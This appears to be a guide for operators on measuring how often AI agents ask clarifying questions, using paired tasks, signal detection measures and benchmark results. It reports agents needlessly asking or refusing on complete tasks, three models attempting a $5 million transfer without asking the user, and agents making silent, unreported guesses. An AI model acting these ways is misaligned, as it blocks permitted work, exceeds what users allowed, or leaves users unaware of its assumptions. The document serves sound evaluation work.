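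1. Collect requests that users have really made, and write down every detail the agent needs. Remove one detail from each to make the version with a gap.
2. Run the versions with gaps a few times with nobody to answer. Drop any that the agent gets right every time, since it doesn't need to ask about those.
3. Label each pair by whether the user could fix a wrong guess.
4. Run both versions at every level, several times each, with the same model, harness and simulated user.
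5. For each run, record the questions the agent asked, whether the result was right, and any assumption it reported.

The complete versions show when an agent asks unnecessary questions. In one complete task from *AgentAbstain*, the user gave the order number, but Claude Opus 4.7 still asked for a customer account ID it didn't need. An operator can add a third version where the answer is in a file, to check whether the agent looks there before asking.

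When a task has a gap and the agent doesn't ask, it has either found the answer, stated an assumption or made a silent guess. Testers should record a silent guess even if it turns out well. For example, Opus 4.7 was told to "finalize" something, which could have meant saving it or sending it, and it saved it. That was the safer choice, but Opus gave no sign that it had noticed the other meaning, so it might choose to send next time.

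The operator should also record what the agent tried to do, because a bad decision may not change the final state. Three models in AgentAbstain tried to transfer $5 million from a personal checking account without asking the user first. The transfers failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

Clarifying questions are easier to track if the agent asks them through a tool, as in Claude Code, because the log then records when it asked and how many questions each message contained. In *PrefIx*, Li and colleagues logged questions and requests for confirmation as tool calls alongside the agent's other actions. Permission prompts need a separate count, or a change in the permission mode will look like a change in how readily the agent asks questions.

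A language model can classify the runs if people check a sample. The AgentAbstain judge's labels differed from the majority view of three human annotators on 4 of 200 responses. In all four, the judge marked the agent as having held back when most annotators thought it hadn't, so these errors overstated how often agents held back.

Each version needs several runs because agents are inconsistent. When AgentAbstain ran GPT-5.5 three times, the model's result changed between runs on 16% of the tasks where it should have held back. For Kimi K2.5, the figure was 37%. The share of pairs each model passed varied by only about three percentage points, so averages are much more reliable than the result on any single task.

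### Separating the threshold from the agent's judgment

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can separate a change in the threshold from a change in judgment. It assumes that each task produces some doubt and the agent asks when its doubt is above a threshold. Tasks with a gap produce more doubt on average than tasks without one, but the two ranges overlap, so at any threshold the agent will ask some needless questions and miss some useful ones.

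The two measures from AgentAbstain described earlier, discrimination and bias toward acting, also work for ask rates. Their usual names are d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and the criterion:

d′ = z(ask rate with a gap) − z(ask rate without)

criterion = −½ [z(ask rate with a gap) + z(ask rate without)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. d′ is the distance between the agent's average doubt on the two kinds of task, and the criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher criterion means the agent is more willing to proceed without asking. A good eagerness setting changes the criterion without changing d′.

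The rates in this table are invented. The last row is a faulty version of "Keep going".

| Level | Asks with a gap | Asks without a gap | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check with me | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Balanced | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Keep going | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Keep going (faulty) | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

For "Balanced", z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37 and the criterion is −½ (0.524 − 0.842) = 0.16.

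In the first three rows, the criterion rises steadily and d′ hardly changes, as intended. The difference between the two ask rates would have been misleading, because it goes from 40 points to 50 and then 35 while the agent's judgment stays about the same. A combined score such as Ask-F1 can also fall when an agent asks less but its judgment is unchanged.

The faulty version asks about the same number of incomplete tasks as the good one. But it still asks about 20% of the complete tasks, the same as "Balanced", so the only questions it has dropped are useful ones. The criterion rises in both versions, so an operator who checked only the criterion would think the setting had worked. The problem shows up in d′, which falls from 1.37 to 0.59.

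The operator has to calculate d′ separately for each level. Averaging the ask rates in the first three rows gives 67% with a gap and 25% without. The resulting d′ is 1.11, which is lower than at any of the three levels. The agent's judgment looks worse only because the average mixes three thresholds. Pooling data from users who have chosen different levels causes the same error.

Small tests can't detect small changes. With 100 pairs and one run of each version, a d′ of 1.37 has a margin of error of about ±0.4. A test of that size can detect a fall to 0.59 but not to 1.1. AgentAbstain's 263 pairs reduced the margin to roughly ±0.25. If an agent never asks or always asks, z is infinite, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of questions and 1 to the number of tasks.

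A level can also be unpleasant to use even when d′ is steady. At "Check with me", the invented agent asks a question on about half of the tasks that have nothing missing. The setting is working correctly, but the agent needs to get better at telling when something is missing before many users will put up with that level.

### Three models given stronger instructions

AgentAbstain ran something close to this test by adding a sentence or a short policy to the agents' prompts. The mild version told the agent that it could ask or decline if an important detail was unclear. The strong version required it to check the request for several kinds of problem and to ask or refuse if it found one. "Held back needlessly" is the share of tasks where the agent should have acted but asked or refused instead.

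| Model | Added instruction | Held back needlessly | d′ | Criterion | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.8% | 1.73 | 0.01 | 59.1% |
| | Mild | 29.1% | 1.79 | −0.34 | 55.5% |
| | Strong | 40.7% | 1.77 | −0.65 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 5.4% | 1.49 | 0.85 | 40.1% |
| | Mild | 9.9% | 1.72 | 0.42 | 55.6% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 1.90 | 0.24 | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 7.6% | 1.32 | 0.76 | 36.9% |
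| | Mild | 14.5% | 1.35 | 0.38 | 47.8% |
| | Strong | 9.5% | 1.80 | 0.40 | 58.2% |

The setting worked as it should with Opus 4.7. The model's criterion moved in even steps and its d′ stayed flat, which means it became more cautious but told the two kinds of task apart as well as before. The share of pairs it passed fell from 59% to 51%, so an operator who judged the levels by that score would have wrongly concluded that the instructions had damaged the agent.

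For DeepSeek, the mild instruction moved the criterion, while the strong one barely moved it further but raised d′ from 1.35 to 1.80. These instructions would fail as two levels of an eagerness setting, because the strong one makes DeepSeek better at judging when to ask but barely changes its threshold for asking. An operator should use the strong wording at every level and change the threshold another way. The improvement in d′ might be smaller on other tasks, because the researchers wrote the strong instruction knowing which kinds of problem the benchmark contained.

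The operator should also repeat the test after changing the harness, because a new harness can change the agent's behavior enough that a user would experience it as a different level. When the researchers moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own software to OpenClaw, with no added instruction, it correctly held back on 92% of tasks, up from 79%, and correctly acted on 70%, down from 76%.

### Common faults

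| Fault | How it shows in the results | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The setting has no effect | Ask rates are about the same at every level | Check that the level reaches the agent, then enforce a question limit |
| The setting works backwards | The criterion falls at a level meant to be more eager | Describe the level in words instead of stating a cost |
| Useful questions disappear | The ask rate falls on tasks with gaps but not on complete ones, and d′ falls | Read the questions that the agent dropped |
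| Stakes make no difference | The ask rate falls as much before irreversible actions as before fixable ones | Enforce the fixed rules outside the model |
| The agent bundles its questions | The agent sends fewer messages but puts more questions in each | Limit the number of questions per message |
| Assumptions go unreported | Silent guesses rise as the ask rate falls | Have the software record each assumption when the agent makes it |

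A setting may have the opposite of its intended effect. In an experiment by Berant and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions more often as the stated cost of a question rose.

The operator needs the labels from step 3 to tell whether the agent takes the stakes into account. Suppose a third of the tasks with gaps involve an irreversible action, and the agent asks about 40% of all the tasks with gaps at "Keep going". It might be asking about all of the irreversible ones and 10% of the rest, which is excellent. It might also be asking about 40% of each, which is dangerous. Under the fixed rules, the ask rate before irreversible actions with an unclear target should stay near 100% at every level, so the operator should analyse those pairs separately.

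Unreported assumptions are easy to miss because the agent seems to be doing as it was told. If the ask rate on tasks with gaps falls from 70% to 40%, the agent proceeds without asking on 60 out of 100 such tasks instead of 30. On the extra 30, it should find the answer or state an assumption. If it does neither, the user has fewer interruptions but more mistakes they don't know about.

### What simulated users can't show

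Testing 100 pairs at three levels, with three runs of each version, takes 1,800 runs, so most operators will need simulated users. When the gap is in the opening request, the choice of simulated user should hardly affect whether the agent asks its first question, because the agent decides that before anyone replies. The choice has a large effect on what happens afterwards.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 retail and airline tasks. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

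The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving more information at once and staying polite when it made mistakes. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, finished in 3 turns, while a person took 8. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed only those, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An operator who chooses a question limit by testing with simulated customers may set it too low for real ones.

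Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't fix this. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty and resembled real customers less overall. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and a better prompt might work.

The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-4o completed 67% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of changing the level, so the operator has to keep the same simulated user throughout.

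Seshadri and colleagues also tested 18 of the tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45% of the time on average, close to its 50% average with simulated users on the same tasks. But people succeeded 31% of the time on the tasks that simulated users had never completed, and only 39% of the time on those that simulated users had completed 60% of the time. Chance explains part of these gaps, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, but simulated users can still match people on average while differing greatly from them on particular tasks.

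The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulations also predicted results less accurately for the second group. Operators should therefore recruit test users who speak and write like their customers.

A simulated user also can't show whether the agent asked too many questions. Zhou and colleagues had both GPT-5.1 and people rate the same conversations. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.1's ratings for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than people's.

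### How people respond to being asked

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on how real people react to clarifying questions. In their experiment, 90 people answered two questions before each of three recommendations, such as which earbuds to buy, and 90 others got the recommendations without being asked anything. People who answered the questions rated their usefulness about 8 out of 10, and only 17% found answering them an effort. Their satisfaction averaged 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who weren't asked any.

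These were good questions, though. The researchers had picked each one from three candidates, and people answered by choosing one of two options. The result suggests that people will happily answer two relevant questions that take a few seconds each, but it doesn't show how they'd feel about answering more.

Satisfaction is also a risky way to compare levels because, as mentioned earlier, people checked recommendations less after answering questions. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't answered questions. They accepted more of the correct recommendations unchanged (76% versus 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% versus 39%).

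In a signal detection analysis that treated acceptance of a correct recommendation as the signal, people's d′ was about 0.66 with questions and 0.56 without. These figures are rough because they pool many people, but they suggest that the questions lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer and left their ability to spot a bad one about the same. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people better. Requests for a change based on personal taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%.

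Users might prefer the level at which the agent asks more questions, yet catch fewer of its mistakes at that level. A survey of their preferences would not reveal this, so the operator could also include a few known errors in the trial tasks and count how many of them users notice at each level.

People differ in how much they want an agent to check with them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions are ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among developers who said they stepped in because agents misunderstood tasks, 66% wanted the agent to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the rest. Bad experiences may make people more willing to answer questions, though the survey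 can't establish that.

The developers also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2%. This supports letting each user choose a level of independence rather than fixing one for each type of work. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it probably comes from individual developers trusting agents with different activities, so users may also want to set exceptions for particular activities. The survey measured independence in general, not tolerance for clarifying questions.

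None of these studies varied the number of questions while keeping their quality the same, so the number people will accept is unknown. An operator can find out for its own users with a small trial. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the conclusions hold. An operator could reuse two questions from their survey: whether the number of clarifying questions felt like too few, about right or too many, and whether answering them took low, medium or high effort.

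The operator could assign people to levels at random and compare their answers. If most complaints at a level are about too many questions, its threshold is too low. If a level gets many complaints about too many questions and many about too few, the operator should check who is making them. If they come from different users, those users need different levels. If the same users make both complaints, moving the threshold will reduce one and increase the other, and the agent needs better judgment about when to ask.
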